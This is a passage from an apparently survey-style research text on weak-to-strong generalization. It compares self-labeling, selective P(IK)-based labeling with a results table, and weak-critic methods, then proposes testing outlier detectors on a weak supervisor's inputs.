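A discarded question can still be useful with a better label. In a second stage, Shi and colleagues had the trained student answer the discarded questions and kept its consistent answers. They then trained the original strong model on both sets. They drew on *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), which attributes the student's gains to its ability to correct the supervisor's errors and to generalize to inputs on which the supervisor is unsure. The second stage added 1.2 points on the grade-school problems and 0.8 on MATH. The MATH gain is four of 500 test questions, so it could easily be due to chance. This approach is similar to using outliers for training, and it also reintroduces self-labeling, which risks confirmation bias.

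In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) decide from the start whose label to use. They train the student to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, using another dataset with correct answers so they can check whether the student was right. If P(IK) is above 0.8 for a new question, the student's own answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the label is 90% the supervisor's answer and 10% a weighted average of the labels on similar questions.

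The table shows accuracy when a model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion. Each task is to judge whether a given answer is correct.

| Task | Supervisor | All weak labels | Best competing loss | Selective labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
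| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

Selective labels beat the supervisor's labels by about 2.5 points on each task, but beat the best competing loss by one point or less. Removing the P(IK) step lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on SciQ, 1.1 on BoolQ and 2.5 on CosmosQA. The P(IK) score also worked when trained on different datasets, with SciQ accuracy between 89.8% and 90.7%.

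The method corrects the score and trains on doubtful inputs with a better label. But P(IK) measures the student's knowledge, not the supervisor's. When neither understands a question, the method keeps most of the supervisor's label, however poor it is.

A weak supervisor can also give criticism, which is easier to get right than a label. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticizes the strong model's answers, and the strong model learns from the criticisms that pass a quality filter. This improved results on instruction following and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem, but its criticism still has to lead toward a better answer. With unfamiliar inputs, the difficulty may therefore shift from labeling to filtering the criticisms.

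### Outlier detectors for a supervisor's inputs

None of these studies, and apparently no other published work, tests an outlier detector on the supervisor's inputs. The trust function comes closest, but it estimates whether an answer is correct, not whether the question is unlike those the supervisor learned from. A detector could measure how far a question's features lie from those of the supervisor's training data. This might catch confident errors that a trust function misses when it has not seen that kind of question either. But the detector would probably share the weakness of open-set detectors, which accept outliers whose features lie among those of the seen classes.

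A direct test would train a supervisor on some topics and have it label a pool that also contains others, with the number of familiar inputs held constant. It would compare a detector with a trust function when both accept the same number of labels, and measure the student's accuracy separately on familiar and unfamiliar topics. The separate measurement matters because even a perfect detector discards useful labels. In the invented example, it would raise the share of correct labels from 85% to 95% but discard 88 correct labels and leave the student no unfamiliar questions to train on. The student would then have to answer unfamiliar questions, which weak-to-strong training is meant to help with, using only what it learned from familiar questions and pretraining.
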